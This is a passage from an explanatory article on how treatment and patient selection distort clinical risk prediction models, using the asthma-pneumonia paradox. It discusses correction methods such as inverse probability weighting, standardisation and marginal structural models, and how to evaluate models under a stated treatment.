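After adjustment for severity and many other illnesses, stable asthma was associated with a 35% lower rate of death (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). For patients having an attack, the estimated death rate was higher, but this estimate is very uncertain because only six of the 17 died. Huang and colleagues suggest that the immune processes behind asthma may help the body fight infection.

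However, intensive care is a collider, because both asthma and severe illness can lead to it. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without it, and 20% of each group are severely ill. Doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care as a precaution, but only the severely ill patients without asthma. Suppose also that intensive care doesn't affect survival.

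| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among severe cases | 50 of 200 (25%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Deaths among mild cases | 16 of 800 (2%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Deaths among all patients | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) |
| Deaths in intensive care | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Asthma is harmful in severe cases, in mild cases and overall. But in intensive care, patients with asthma die a third as often as those without it, because 80% of those with asthma were never very ill.

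The reversal can occur even if doctors don't send every patient with asthma to intensive care. If they sent all the severe cases in both groups and 56 of the 800 mild cases with asthma (7%), the two groups' death rates in intensive care would be equal, at about 20%. If they sent more than 56, asthma would look protective.

If the records included a perfect measure of severity, a model builder could compare severe cases with other severe cases and recover the correct figures, 25% and 20%. Huang and colleagues adjusted for a severity score from the first day in intensive care, which should remove some of the distortion. Adding this score and some other variables moved the hazard ratio from 0.58 to 0.63. A better measure of severity might have moved it further.

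They also calculated an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded confounder would have to be related to both asthma and death to explain away the result. It was about 2, which they took as a sign that the finding was robust. But an E-value covers only confounding, not the way patients were selected for intensive care. The confidence interval also reaches 0.97, so by the same formula a confounder with a strength of only about 1.2 could extend it to include no effect.

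### The same problem in hospital data

If the invented example used hospital admission instead of intensive care, the 800 mild cases without asthma would stay at home and never enter the database. A model trained on the remaining 1,200 patients would predict a 6.6% risk of death with asthma and 20% without it, even though asthma is harmful and hospital treatment has no effect in the example.

The pneumonia database could have this problem too. Its many measures of severity would reduce the distortion, but they are imperfect, partly because staff recorded some of them after treatment began.

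The best way to check for this kind of selection is to count people who never reached hospital. Aveyard, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Association between pre-existing respiratory disease and its treatment, and severe COVID-19*, followed 8.26 million adults registered with family doctors in England during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The asthma diagnoses came from the family doctors' records, so the severity of the later infection could not affect them. This also largely removes the coding explanation. Compared with people without asthma, and after adjustment for age, other illnesses and social factors, people with asthma had:

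- an 18% higher rate of hospital admission for COVID-19 (95% confidence interval 13% to 24%)
- an 8% higher rate of intensive care, which could be chance (−7% to 25%)
- almost the same rate of death from COVID-19 (1% lower, with an interval from 9% lower to 7% higher).

Dividing the relative death rate by the relative admission rate (0.99 ÷ 1.18) gives about 0.84, so people with asthma had roughly 16% fewer deaths per admission than people without it. This figure is approximate because some people died outside hospital. But it suggests that asthma would have appeared protective in a model trained only on the inpatients, even though it was not protective in the whole population.

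The study still doesn't show why. Doctors may have admitted people with asthma who were less ill, or those people may have been just as ill and hospital treatment saved more of them. The small increase in intensive care fits the first explanation slightly better, because it suggests that many of the extra patients did not become critically ill. Aveyard and colleagues add that people with asthma may have taken more care to avoid infection, in which case these figures underestimate their risk once infected.

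Data from New York seem to point the other way. *Exploring Asthma as a Protective Factor in COVID-19 Outcomes* (2025) reports that, among inpatients and outpatients diagnosed with COVID-19 at six hospitals, people with asthma had less than half the odds of admission and 36% lower odds of death. Including outpatients makes this better than a study of inpatients alone, but everyone in it had still gone to one of the hospitals and been diagnosed. If people with asthma went there with milder symptoms than others, they would look protected for the same reason as in the invented example.

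### Steroids and the immune system

There are two main biological explanations. Inhaled steroids, which many people with asthma use every day, might calm harmful inflammation in the lungs, or the immune system of someone with asthma might respond to infection in a more helpful way.

The evidence on inhaled steroids is mixed. Myles and colleagues reported the most favourable result, finding that patients taking them before admission had about a third of the odds of a severe outcome. In the British COVID-19 data, Bloom and colleagues found that patients aged 50 and over with asthma who used inhaled steroids had a 14% lower rate of death than patients without lung disease. Patients of that age with asthma who did not use them had almost the same rate as those without lung disease.

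Other studies found no benefit:

- Aveyard and colleagues found a 15% higher rate of COVID-19 death among regular users in the general population, even after adjusting for lung disease. People with worse asthma use more steroids, which could explain this.
- *The influence of prior use of inhaled corticosteroids on COVID-19 outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, put the odds ratio for death at 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.16).
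- Terraneo and colleagues saw no difference between users and non-users among their 139 pneumonia patients with asthma.
- Almirall, Bolíbar and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases*, saw none among 256 people with asthma and pneumonia in eastern Spain. They included people treated at home, which avoids the problem of hospital-only data, but only 22 of the 256 used inhaled steroids and only four died.

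The meta-analysis is the strongest evidence here against a large benefit, at least for COVID-19. Inhaled steroids are also unlikely to explain the original pneumonia data, because American doctors prescribed them much less in the late 1980s than they do now.

Part of the evidence for an immune effect comes from *Differences in Mortality Among Patients With Asthma and COPD Hospitalized With COVID-19* (Liu, Rajeevan and colleagues, 2023), a study of 8,395 patients admitted between March 2020 and April 2021. Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* reports that 5% of the 969 patients with asthma alone died, compared with 11% of the 5,526 with no airway disease. After adjustment for age, diabetes and other factors, patients with asthma had 35% lower odds of death.

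Liu and colleagues looked at eosinophils, white blood cells that are often plentiful in people with asthma. Patients with high counts had lower odds of death whether or not they had asthma. But adjusting for these counts only moved the odds ratio for asthma from 0.65 to 0.67, so eosinophils explain almost none of the difference. The counts are also an imperfect measure of the immune system before the illness, since severe infection can lower them and a high count may partly reflect milder illness.

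The patients with asthma also had slightly less organ failure. An immune benefit could explain this, but so could earlier arrival or the admission of milder cases. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart unless they know how ill people were before they came to hospital.

Treatment data from the same study show confounding by indication. Patients who received intravenous methylprednisolone, a steroid, had nearly five times the odds of death, which Liu and colleagues expected because doctors reserved the drug for severe cases. In the British influenza data, steroids given in hospital were associated with better outcomes in patients with asthma and worse outcomes in the others. Doctors gave steroids to patients with asthma to treat asthma attacks, and probably often gave them to the other patients because they were desperately ill.

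### Why the explanation matters for the model

A model builder who sees a negative score for asthma may want to raise it immediately. Whether that is right depends on the explanation, at least when the model is meant to help doctors decide whom to send home:

| Why asthma looks protective | Risk for a patient with asthma at home | What to do about the asthma score |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care or other hospital treatment | Higher than the model predicts | Raise it |
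| Admission of milder cases | Higher than predicted for a given severity | Measure severity better or include outpatients, then check again |
| Earlier arrival | Depends on how long the patient has been ill | Add the number of days since symptoms began |
| Inhaled steroids | Low while the patient keeps taking them | Leave it low for those who use them |
| Another biological effect | Truly low | Leave it low |
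| Coding | Unknown | Correct the records first |

Inhaled steroids are a treatment too, but patients take them at home, so sending someone home does not remove that protection as it removes intensive care or intravenous steroids. Besides establishing that treatment explains the low risk, the builder therefore has to ask whether the treatment would continue after the decision that the model informs.

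The evidence may also support giving different scores to different patients with asthma. Among British COVID-19 patients aged 16 to 49, compared with those without asthma, the death rate was about twice as high for those with severe asthma and about the same for those with milder asthma. A single yes-or-no asthma feature gives both groups the same score. Recording a patient's asthma drugs and whether the patient is having an attack might help more than any change to the overall asthma score.

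If the protection is biological, raising the score would be a mistake. Suppose patients with asthma and mild pneumonia truly have a 0.6% risk of death at home, but the builder edits the model to give them 2% because asthma is widely considered dangerous. With the pneumonia project's 1% target, doctors following the model would admit all of them. These patients would fill beds that others need and face the hazards of a hospital stay, with little to gain.

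## Correcting the model

When a risk factor looks protective because of treatment, model builders can either edit the model by hand or estimate the risk patients would face under a specified treatment. Editing takes minutes and doesn't require treatment records, but someone has to guess the size of the correction. Estimation can replace that guess with a value calculated from data, if the hospital recorded both the treatment and the doctors' reasons for giving it.

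### Quick repairs

Caruana and colleagues mention several quick repairs. A builder can set the asthma term to zero, redraw its graph, drop the feature, retrain without asthma patients, or change those patients' recorded outcome to death. The table shows these repairs applied to the invented hospital, using a model whose only feature is asthma. The last row shows the risks without intensive care, which the model should predict if doctors will use it to decide who needs that care.

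| Repair | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| Set the asthma term to zero | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Turn the asthma graph upside down | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Drop asthma and retrain | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Retrain without the patients with asthma | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Relabel all patients with asthma as deaths | 100% | 10.8% |
| Correct risk without intensive care | 20% | 12% |

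Removing a term from a GA2M leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged. Here that average is 10.6%, the death rate of all 10,000 patients. After the asthma term is removed, the model no longer lowers its prediction for patients with asthma, but it still predicts only about half the risk they would face without intensive care.

Redrawing the graph can produce any prediction, so the result depends on the judgement of the person drawing it. Turning the graph upside down assumes that the model's estimate of the effect has the right size and only the wrong sign. But the size of a reversed effect depends on how much extra care the patients received, so it doesn't show how dangerous asthma is. Even a doctor who knew the correct effect could make the wrong correction. In the invented hospital, asthma raises the log-odds of death by 0.61 when nobody gets intensive care. Adding 0.61 to the log-odds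 for the other patients' 10.8% risk gives a risk of only 18%, because intensive care has lowered the 10.8% as well.

Dropping asthma before training gives the same 10.6% in this simple model. With more features, one that is correlated with asthma can bring the reversed signal back. The pneumonia data, for example, include wheezing as a separate feature. Suppose 400 of the 500 patients with asthma wheeze, as do 400 of the other 9,500, and wheezing itself affects neither care nor survival. Of the 800 patients who wheeze, 9.1% die, compared with 10.8% of the rest, so a model trained without the asthma feature would predict a lower risk for patients who wheeze. But if nobody got intensive care, 16% of the patients who wheeze would die, compared with 12% of the rest.

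If asthma is left out of training, the model can give wheezing a misleadingly protective score instead. Setting the asthma term to zero after training largely avoids this problem, because the asthma term accounts for the low death rate during training and wheezing gets a score near zero. A builder who zeroes the term should therefore not retrain the rest of the model.

Retraining the model without the patients who have asthma prevents their low death rate from affecting what it learns about other features. But the model then contains no information about asthma, and the 10.8% risk of death it predicts for these patients is based only on patients without asthma. This repair makes most sense if the hospital also stops using the model for patients with asthma and leaves those decisions to doctors. In the invented hospital, that would affect one patient in 20.

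Relabelling patients with asthma as deaths would stop the model from sending them home, but a predicted risk of 100% is useless for anything else. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that this relabelling confuses care with death. The false deaths can also distort the risk predicted from other features. A model that used wheezing but not asthma would predict a 55% risk for everyone who wheezes, including the 400 who don't have asthma. A more careful version redefines the outcome for all patients, as the 2005 pneumonia study did when it counted intensive care for respiratory failure as a dire outcome.

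These repairs correct only the feature that somebody noticed. If intensive care also lowered the apparent risk of patients with low blood pressure, editing the asthma term would leave that error in place.

### Adding treatment as a predictor

If the records show who received intensive care, a builder can add it as a feature and set it to "no" when making predictions. In the invented hospital, a logistic regression with one weight for asthma and one for intensive care predicts an 18% risk for patients with asthma who don't get intensive care. The prediction is below 20% because a single weight for intensive care lowers everyone's odds of death by the same proportion, while the care itself helps patients with asthma slightly more. Adding an interaction between asthma and intensive care gives exactly 20%.

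Another way to let the effect vary is to train separate models for treated and untreated patients. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single model may shrink the estimated effect of treatment towards zero, while separate models can be noisy if one group is much smaller. In the invented hospital, a model for untreated patients would have to learn about asthma from only 50 people.

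*Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended* (Groenwold, Moons and colleagues, 2016) compared four ways of handling treatment, using simulated patients whose true untreated risk was known. Each dataset had 1,000 patients, two predictors of the outcome, and a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. Higher-risk patients were more likely to be treated. Patients counted as needing treatment if their true untreated risk was above 10%, and the table shows the share of these patients that each model missed.

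| How the model handled treatment | Missed, both predictors recorded | Missed, one predictor unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 25% | 35% |
| Used only untreated patients | 12% | 50% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 20% | 36% |
| Added it as a predictor | 6% | 41% |

When both predictors were recorded, adding treatment to the model was clearly the best approach, and Groenwold and colleagues recommend it. The four AUCs, all between 0.789 and 0.799, were too close to show this.

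When one predictor was missing from the records, a model that included treatment missed more patients who needed treatment than a model that ignored it. Doctors in the simulation still used the missing predictor, so they treated the sicker patients, and the untreated patients looked safer than they should have. When Groenwold and colleagues doubled that predictor's effect on the outcome, the model that included treatment missed 73% of the patients who needed treatment, compared with 38% for the model that ignored it. Their recommendation is therefore sound only if the records contain the main reasons for treatment.

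Weighting did poorly here because Groenwold and colleagues weighted both treated and untreated patients, then left treatment out of the final model. This estimates the risk if a coin toss decided who got the treatment. For patients with asthma in the invented hospital, it would give 13%, halfway between the 6% with intensive care and the 20% without it. One easy fix is to include treatment in the weighted model, which they acknowledge would improve the method. Another is to weight only the untreated patients.

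### Weighting the untreated patients

Inverse probability weighting makes the untreated patients stand in for everyone. To estimate the risk without intensive care, a builder would take these steps:

1. Estimate the treatment policy from the recorded features. In the invented hospital, 10% of patients with asthma and 85% of the others go without intensive care.
2. Give each untreated patient a weight of one over that probability, which is 10 with asthma and about 1.18 without it.
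3. Train the risk model on the weighted untreated patients.

The 50 untreated patients with asthma, 10 of whom died, now stand for all 500. Their weighted number of deaths is 100, which gives the correct risk of 20%. The 8,075 untreated patients without asthma stand for 9,500, with a risk of 12%.

The estimate is still imprecise because it comes from only 50 patients. Ten deaths among 50 people give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Software that counts the weights as real patients would report about 17% to 24%, as if 500 people had gone without intensive care. Repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the original patients avoids this error.

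In this example, the weights don't change the estimate for asthma, because every untreated patient with asthma has the same weight. They matter when doctors chose patients for a reason that the final model leaves out. Suppose that half of the patients with asthma are severely ill and that doctors keep nearly all of these out of the ordinary wards:

| Patients with asthma | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
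| Patients | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Without intensive care | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Deaths among them | 3 (30%) | 4 (10%) | 7 (14%) |
| Weight | 25 | 6.25 | |
| Weighted deaths | 75 of 250 | 25 of 250 | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Without weighting, a model trained on the untreated patients would predict 14%, because most of them had mild illness. Weighting raises the prediction to 20%.

If severity is known when the model makes its prediction, the builder should normally include it as a feature. But measuring it might require a scan that patients only have after admission. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model's predictors separately from the variables that correct for confounding. The predictors must be available when the decision is made, while the other variables are only needed during training.

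Training only on treated patients causes the same kind of problem, as in the ECMO studies. Van Geloven and colleagues give another example, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery and is based only on people who had the operation.

### Standardisation

Standardisation, also called the g-formula, gets to the same number from the other direction. The builder models the outcome using treatment and all the reasons for it, sets treatment to "none" for everyone, and averages the predictions over any variable that the final model will not use. For the patients with asthma in the last table, the calculation is:

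risk without intensive care = Σ P(death | asthma, severity s, no intensive care) × P(severity s | asthma)

This is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 20%. It is the back-door formula applied within the group of patients with asthma.

Weighting requires a good model of doctors' decisions, while standardisation requires a good model of deaths. Both models are easy to get right with two groups and one yes/no variable, and the two methods then give the same answer. With 46 features the answers may differ, and a large difference suggests that at least one model is wrong. Doubly robust methods combine the two models and give the right answer if either is correct, but like weighting and standardisation, they need the reasons for treatment to be on record.

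Zugna and colleagues used standardisation to simulate their prostate cancer patients without surgery. They modelled each patient's monthly chance of the cancer spreading and of dying from something else, then simulated ten patients for each real one.

The large simulated sample makes the results look more certain than they are. The AUC of the model trained on it has a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85, but Zugna and colleagues explain that this interval does not include the uncertainty in the models used for the simulation. Those models were fitted to data with only 48 cases of spreading cancer.

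### Treatment that starts later

The methods so far assume one treatment decision at the start. Many treatments begin after the prediction but before the outcome, like the statins that QRISK3's developers ignored. A developer could exclude everyone who started treatment in that period, but this would leave the people who never needed it, who tend to be unusually healthy.

Adjusting for later health doesn't solve the problem either. High cholesterol in year three leads doctors to prescribe statins, so it confounds the effect of later treatment. But earlier statins lower year-three cholesterol, so it also mediates their effect. Adjusting for it removes part of the earlier treatment's benefit from the estimate. A patient's future cholesterol is also unknown at the time of prediction.

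Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, propose a solution based on weights. A marginal structural model uses one weight per person, built up year by year:

weight = Π P(treatment in year k | earlier treatment, features at the start) / P(treatment in year k | earlier treatment, features up to year k)

Π means multiplying over all the years, and "treatment in year k" is whatever the person received that year, including none. Someone whose cholesterol rises but who stays off statins gets a large weight, to represent similar people who started them. The builder then trains the model on the weighted data, using each person's features at the start and treatment in every year. Setting all the treatments to "none" gives the risk without treatment now or later.

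In one of Sperrin and colleagues' simulations, half the patients were on treatment at each of two times. The marginal structural model, which predicted untreated risk accurately, put 29.2% of patients above a 40% treatment threshold. A model that included treatment only at the start put 15.1% above it, and a model that ignored treatment put 2.9%. Adding treatment as a predictor, as Groenwold and colleagues recommend, therefore corrected only part of the error.

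The difference was smaller in real data on 2.97 million people in England, of whom 5.7% started a statin during follow-up. With a 10% threshold, 22.6% of people would have qualified for statins under a model that ignored these later prescriptions, compared with 26.2% under the marginal structural model, a difference of about 107,000 people. The true difference may be larger, because the marginal structural model estimated that statins lowered the odds of cardiovascular disease by only about 10%. Trials usually find a larger effect, which suggests that some confounding by indication remained.

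*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* describes a simpler alternative, which is to stop following people when they start treatment and give more weight to similar people who stay untreated. Without the weights, this approach assumes that people who start treatment are no sicker than those who don't.

### Using results from randomised trials

A trial can measure the effect of the treatment, which is the hardest number to estimate from hospital records. Suppose a trial had found that intensive care multiplies the risk of death for patients with asthma by 0.3. The 27 deaths in intensive care would then correspond to 27 ÷ 0.3 = 90 deaths without it. Adding the 10 deaths among untreated patients gives 100 deaths among 500 patients, or a 20% risk of death without intensive care.

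This calculation doesn't require a record of why doctors chose particular patients, as long as the relative effect is the same for severe and mild cases. But the result depends heavily on the trial's figure. If the true figure were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the estimated risk without intensive care would be 13%, and if it were 0.2, 29%. The method is better suited to drugs than to intensive care, because few ethics committees would allow a trial that withheld intensive care from people likely to need it.

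Researchers more often apply a trial's effect to an existing model's prediction. *Making predictions under interventions* (2024), a study based on New Zealand's PREDICT data, cautions that this approach assumes the prediction is the risk without treatment. In the invented hospital, multiplying the 7.4% by 0.3 would suggest that intensive care lowers the risk of patients with asthma to 2.2%, a benefit of about 5 percentage points instead of 14. In the same study, a non-causal model often gave results similar to those of the causal approaches.

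Xu and colleagues used trial results to correct a model for treatment that patients started later. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) call this approach pragmatic and promising.

Builders can also train a model on the trial's own patients. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, so an ordinary model of the untreated group predicts risk without treatment. Ignoring treatment is still a mistake. In Groenwold and colleagues' simulated trials, a model that ignored treatment missed 21% of the patients who needed it, compared with 6% for a model that included treatment.

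Pajouheshnia (2019) adds that trial data are often more complete than other records but may come from unusual patients and hospitals. Trials are also often too small for detailed predictions. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* recommends keeping models built from trial data simple. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that when participants stop treatment or drop out, even trial data may need the methods for treatment that changes over time.

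### What the estimates assume

Gutman and colleagues formally set out several conditions for estimating an untreated risk from hospital records. The most troublesome condition requires the records to contain every important reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity in the example above, all 50 untreated patients would have had a weight of 10, and the estimate would have been 14% instead of 20%. No test on the data can detect this error, and adding more patients of the same kind does not reduce it.

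Positivity is easier to check, because a model builder can count the untreated patients of each kind. If 499 of the 500 patients with asthma had gone to intensive care, the remaining one would have a weight of 500. The estimated risk of death without intensive care for patients with asthma would be 0% if that patient lived and 100% if the patient died. Capping the weights makes such estimates more stable but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

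If all 500 patients with asthma had gone to intensive care, weighting could not produce an estimate. A logistic regression with treatment as a predictor would still give one, of about 17%, by assuming that intensive care reduces the odds of death as much for patients with asthma as for the others. Nothing in the output would show that the data included no untreated patients with asthma.

The treatment must also be well defined. "Intensive care" may mean a ventilator in one hospital and close observation in another, in which case an estimate describes an unknown mixture of the two. Similarly, "no intensive care" could mean care on an ordinary ward or staying at home. The pneumonia database covers only inpatients, so no weighting or standardisation can recover the risk at home from it.

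Gutman and colleagues also require that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, an assumption that may fail when intensive-care beds are scarce. They recommend building a model around a single decision at a definite time and using only information from before that decision. The pneumonia data break this rule because staff recorded some values after treatment began.

Selecting patients on a collider can also mislead. Van Geloven and colleagues describe models in which obesity appears to lower the risk of death among people with heart disease, perhaps because heart disease in people who are not obese has other, more dangerous causes.

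### When some reasons are unrecorded

Doctors often act on information that isn't in the records, such as how frail a patient looks. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this problem. Its main example is allocating housing to homeless people, where caseworkers learn things in conversation that they don't write down, but the same mathematics applies to allocating hospital beds.

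Ordinary weighting divides by e(X), the probability that a patient with recorded features X goes untreated. Edmonds and colleagues replace it with Z, the unknown probability given both the recorded features and the unrecorded reasons. Since nobody can estimate Z, they consider every value that meets certain conditions and choose the score that does best in the worst case:

maximize over β the minimum over Z of E[log P_β(Y | X) / Z | T = 0]

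Here β is the set of weights in the risk score, Y is the outcome, T = 0 means no treatment, and log P_β(Y | X) measures how well the score predicts the outcome. The set of allowed values of Z, called the uncertainty set, has four conditions:

- **Size:** E[1/Z | T = 0] = 1/P(T = 0). The weighted untreated patients must add up to the whole population. In the invented hospital, 8,125 of 10,000 patients are untreated, so their average weight must be 1.23.
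- **Mix of patients:** W(P_X, Q_X) = 0. The weighted untreated patients (Q) must have the same recorded features as the whole population (P), including 5% with asthma. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. In real samples, Edmonds and colleagues allow a small distance.
- **Limit on hidden reasons:** 1/Γ ≤ [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] × [(1 − Z) / Z] ≤ Γ. Unrecorded reasons can multiply or divide a patient's odds of going untreated by at most Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, there are no hidden reasons and the method becomes ordinary weighting.
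- **Sensible past decisions:** E[Y/Z | T = 0] ≤ E[Y/e(X) | T = 0], where Y is 1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. This assumes that decision-makers used their extra information to treat people at higher risk, so the true untreated risk is on average at least as high as ordinary weighting suggests.

If nobody had recorded severity in the example with severe and mild asthma, ordinary weighting would put the risk of death without treatment at 14%. Severity changes the odds of going untreated by a factor of up to about 2.7, so we set Γ to 2.7. Each of the 50 untreated patients can then have a weight between about 4 and 25, as long as the weights add up to 500. Giving the seven who died the smallest weights makes the estimated risk 6%, and giving them the largest makes it 35%. If past decisions were sensible within this group, the risk is between 14% and 35%, a range that includes the true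 20%.

For a single group like this, the worst case is the allowed risk closest to 50%, so the method would predict about 35%. This figure is cautious rather than a best estimate. It might suit deciding whom to send home, but it would exaggerate the benefit of intensive care.

Edmonds and colleagues tested the method on 15 public datasets, on subjects ranging from wine quality to spam email. The data were semi-synthetic, meaning the features and outcomes were real but the researchers simulated who received treatment. This let them make treatment depend on the outcome, as if decision-makers had hidden information about it. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. A model trained on everyone's untreated outcomes had an error of 0.050.

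| Effect of hidden information on the odds of going untreated | Ordinary weighting | Doubly robust method | Edmonds and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.121 |
| 20-fold | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.145 |
| 55-fold | 0.253 | 0.235 | 0.167 |

In each row, Γ is set to the size of the hidden effect. The last row gives the study's headline result, a 28.9% reduction in calibration error compared with the doubly robust method. But the hidden information in that row is extremely strong, and none of the methods worked well. By another measure of fit, the new method's predictions were barely better than assigning everyone a 50% risk.

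When there was no hidden information, the new method did worse than ordinary weighting. Its calibration error was 0.074 with Γ set to about 2.7 and 0.109 with Γ at about 7.4, compared with 0.061 for ordinary weighting. Model builders can't estimate Γ from the data, so they have to ask experts how strongly unrecorded reasons might have affected treatment, and they should try several values.

The assumption that past decisions were sensible can also worsen calibration. When hidden information always led decision-makers to favour people at lower risk, the method's calibration error was 0.149, compared with 0.137 for ordinary weighting. Dropping the assumption reduced it to 0.111. This matters in medicine because doctors may withhold surgery or intensive care from patients who seem too frail to benefit. Anyone applying the method to hospital records should first ask doctors whether their unrecorded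 reasons usually led them to favour higher-risk or lower-risk patients.

The method has not yet been tested on real treatment decisions. It also becomes slow with large datasets, because the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of patients. The 14,199 pneumonia patients could require up to about 200 million constraints. Edmonds and colleagues trained on 1,500 cases at a time and suggest adding constraints in stages.

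### Choosing a repair

| What the data contain | Reasonable option |
|---|---|
| No record of treatment | Set the term to zero or redraw it with doctors' advice, or stop using the model for these patients |
| Treatment at the start and the main reasons for it | Add treatment as a predictor, with interactions |
| The same, but some reasons are unavailable when doctors use the model | Weighting or standardisation, preferably both |
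| Treatment that starts or changes later | Marginal structural model, or standardisation over time |
| A randomised trial with an untreated group | Train on the trial if it is large enough and its patients are similar |
| Treatment records and a reliable trial result | Use the trial's effect to estimate deaths without treatment |
| Important reasons missing | Report a range for several values of Γ, or use Edmonds and colleagues' method |
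| No untreated patients of some kind | Make no prediction of untreated risk for them |

Making no prediction is often a good choice. Gutman and colleagues' framework makes no recommendation when the data leave it unclear whether a treatment would help or harm a patient, so the doctor decides as before.

None of the 46 features in the pneumonia model is a treatment, and all the patients were in hospital. For deciding whom to send home, the defensible choices are therefore to redraw the asthma term on medical advice or not to use the model for patients with asthma. Redrawing the term gives doctors a risk estimate for every patient, but for patients with asthma that estimate is a medical opinion, and the hospital should label it as one.

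## Evaluating the model before it is used

Model builders usually set some patients aside before training, then check the model's predictions against what happened to them. This held-out test catches overfitting, which occurs when a model learns quirks of its training patients that don't recur in others. It can't catch a risk factor that treatment has reversed, because the same doctors treated the held-out patients in the same way.

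### Why a held-out test misses the reversal

Suppose the invented hospital treats another 10,000 patients as before and uses them to test two models whose only predictor is asthma. The reversed model predicts the risk under observed care, which is 7.4% with asthma and 10.8% without it. The corrected model predicts the risk without intensive care, which is 20% with asthma and 12% without it.

| | What happened | Reversed model | Corrected model |
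|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with asthma | 37 | 37 | 100 |
| Deaths without asthma | 1,026 | 1,026 | 1,140 |
| AUC | | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Brier score | | 0.0949 | 0.0959 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The reversed model scores better on every measure. It is perfectly calibrated, while the corrected model predicts 177 too many deaths and ranks patients slightly worse than chance. Anyone choosing between them on these results would pick the model that makes patients with asthma look safest to send home.

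Stricter versions of the same test don't help. Checking calibration separately for patients with asthma would show no error, since 7.4% of them do die. A test at a second hospital could reveal a problem if that hospital treated asthma differently, but not which model to trust. If the second hospital sent half of its patients with asthma to intensive care, 13% of them would die, and predictions of 7.4% and 20% would both look wrong.

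*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) demonstrates the same mistake in a simulation. About half of the simulated patients received a treatment, and the aim was to predict everyone's outcome without it. One model ignored treatment, and the other weighted the untreated patients to represent everyone. In an ordinary test, the model that ignored treatment had the lower average squared error, 2.9 against 5.5. In a simulated population without treatment, its error was 3.6, compared with 1.0 for the weighted model.

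### Testing predictions under a stated treatment

A fair test of the corrected model would compare its predictions with what would have happened if nobody had received intensive care. Inverse probability weighting, which can train such a model, can also test it. The tester keeps only the test patients who did not receive intensive care, weights them by the same method, and calculates the calibration, Brier score and AUC on this weighted group.

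Boyer and colleagues' formula for the Brier score under treatment *a* is:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ [I(Aᵢ = a) / e(Xᵢ)] × (Yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here n is the number of test patients, and I(Aᵢ = a) is 1 if patient i received treatment *a* and 0 otherwise. The term e(Xᵢ) is the probability of receiving treatment *a* given the recorded reasons for treatment, Yᵢ is the outcome, and pᵢ is the model's prediction. To check calibration, the tester compares the average prediction with the weighted share of patients who died. To calculate the AUC, the tester pairs each patient who died with each patient who survived and weights each pair by the product of the two patients' weights.

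With the weights used earlier for the invented hospital (10 for each untreated patient with asthma and about 1.18 for each of the others), the results are the other way round:

| | Weighted outcome | Reversed model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with asthma | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Deaths without asthma | 1,140 | 1,026 | 1,140 |
| AUC | | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Brier score | | 0.1093 | 0.1083 |

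The AUC is easy to check by hand. Patients with asthma make up 100 of the 1,240 weighted deaths (8.1%) and 400 of the 8,760 weighted survivors (4.6%). The AUC of a model with only two possible predictions is 0.5 plus or minus half the difference between these shares, which gives 0.52 for the corrected model and 0.48 for the reversed one.

The AUC and Brier score barely distinguish the two models, because only one patient in 20 has asthma. Calibration among patients with asthma shows the difference far more clearly, with 37 predicted deaths against 100. Both Brier scores are worse than in the first table because more people die without intensive care. A tester should therefore compare models under the same treatment, and not compare a weighted score with an unweighted one.

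Testing the model on the untreated patients without weighting them can give misleading results. In the earlier example in which half of the patients with asthma were severely ill, 7 of the 50 untreated patients with asthma died (14%). A model that correctly predicted a 20% risk without treatment would seem to overestimate the risk, and one that predicted 14% would look perfect. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, compared the unweighted and weighted tests in simulations. For predictions without treatment, the unweighted test made a correct model look miscalibrated and overstated how well the model ranked patients. The weighted test assessed both correctly.

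Keogh and van Geloven's version of the test also handles treatments that start or stop over time. It counts each test patient only until their treatment departs from the one in question, then gives more weight to similar patients who continued. They applied it to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019, holding back 30% of the data for testing. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

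The average predicted risk was 54% without a transplant and 12% with one. The c-index (a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen) was 0.75 for predictions without a transplant and 0.56 for predictions with one. The model could identify fairly well who would deteriorate without a new liver, but it was little better than chance at identifying who would do badly after receiving one, and both matter when allocating livers.

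### What the weighted test assumes

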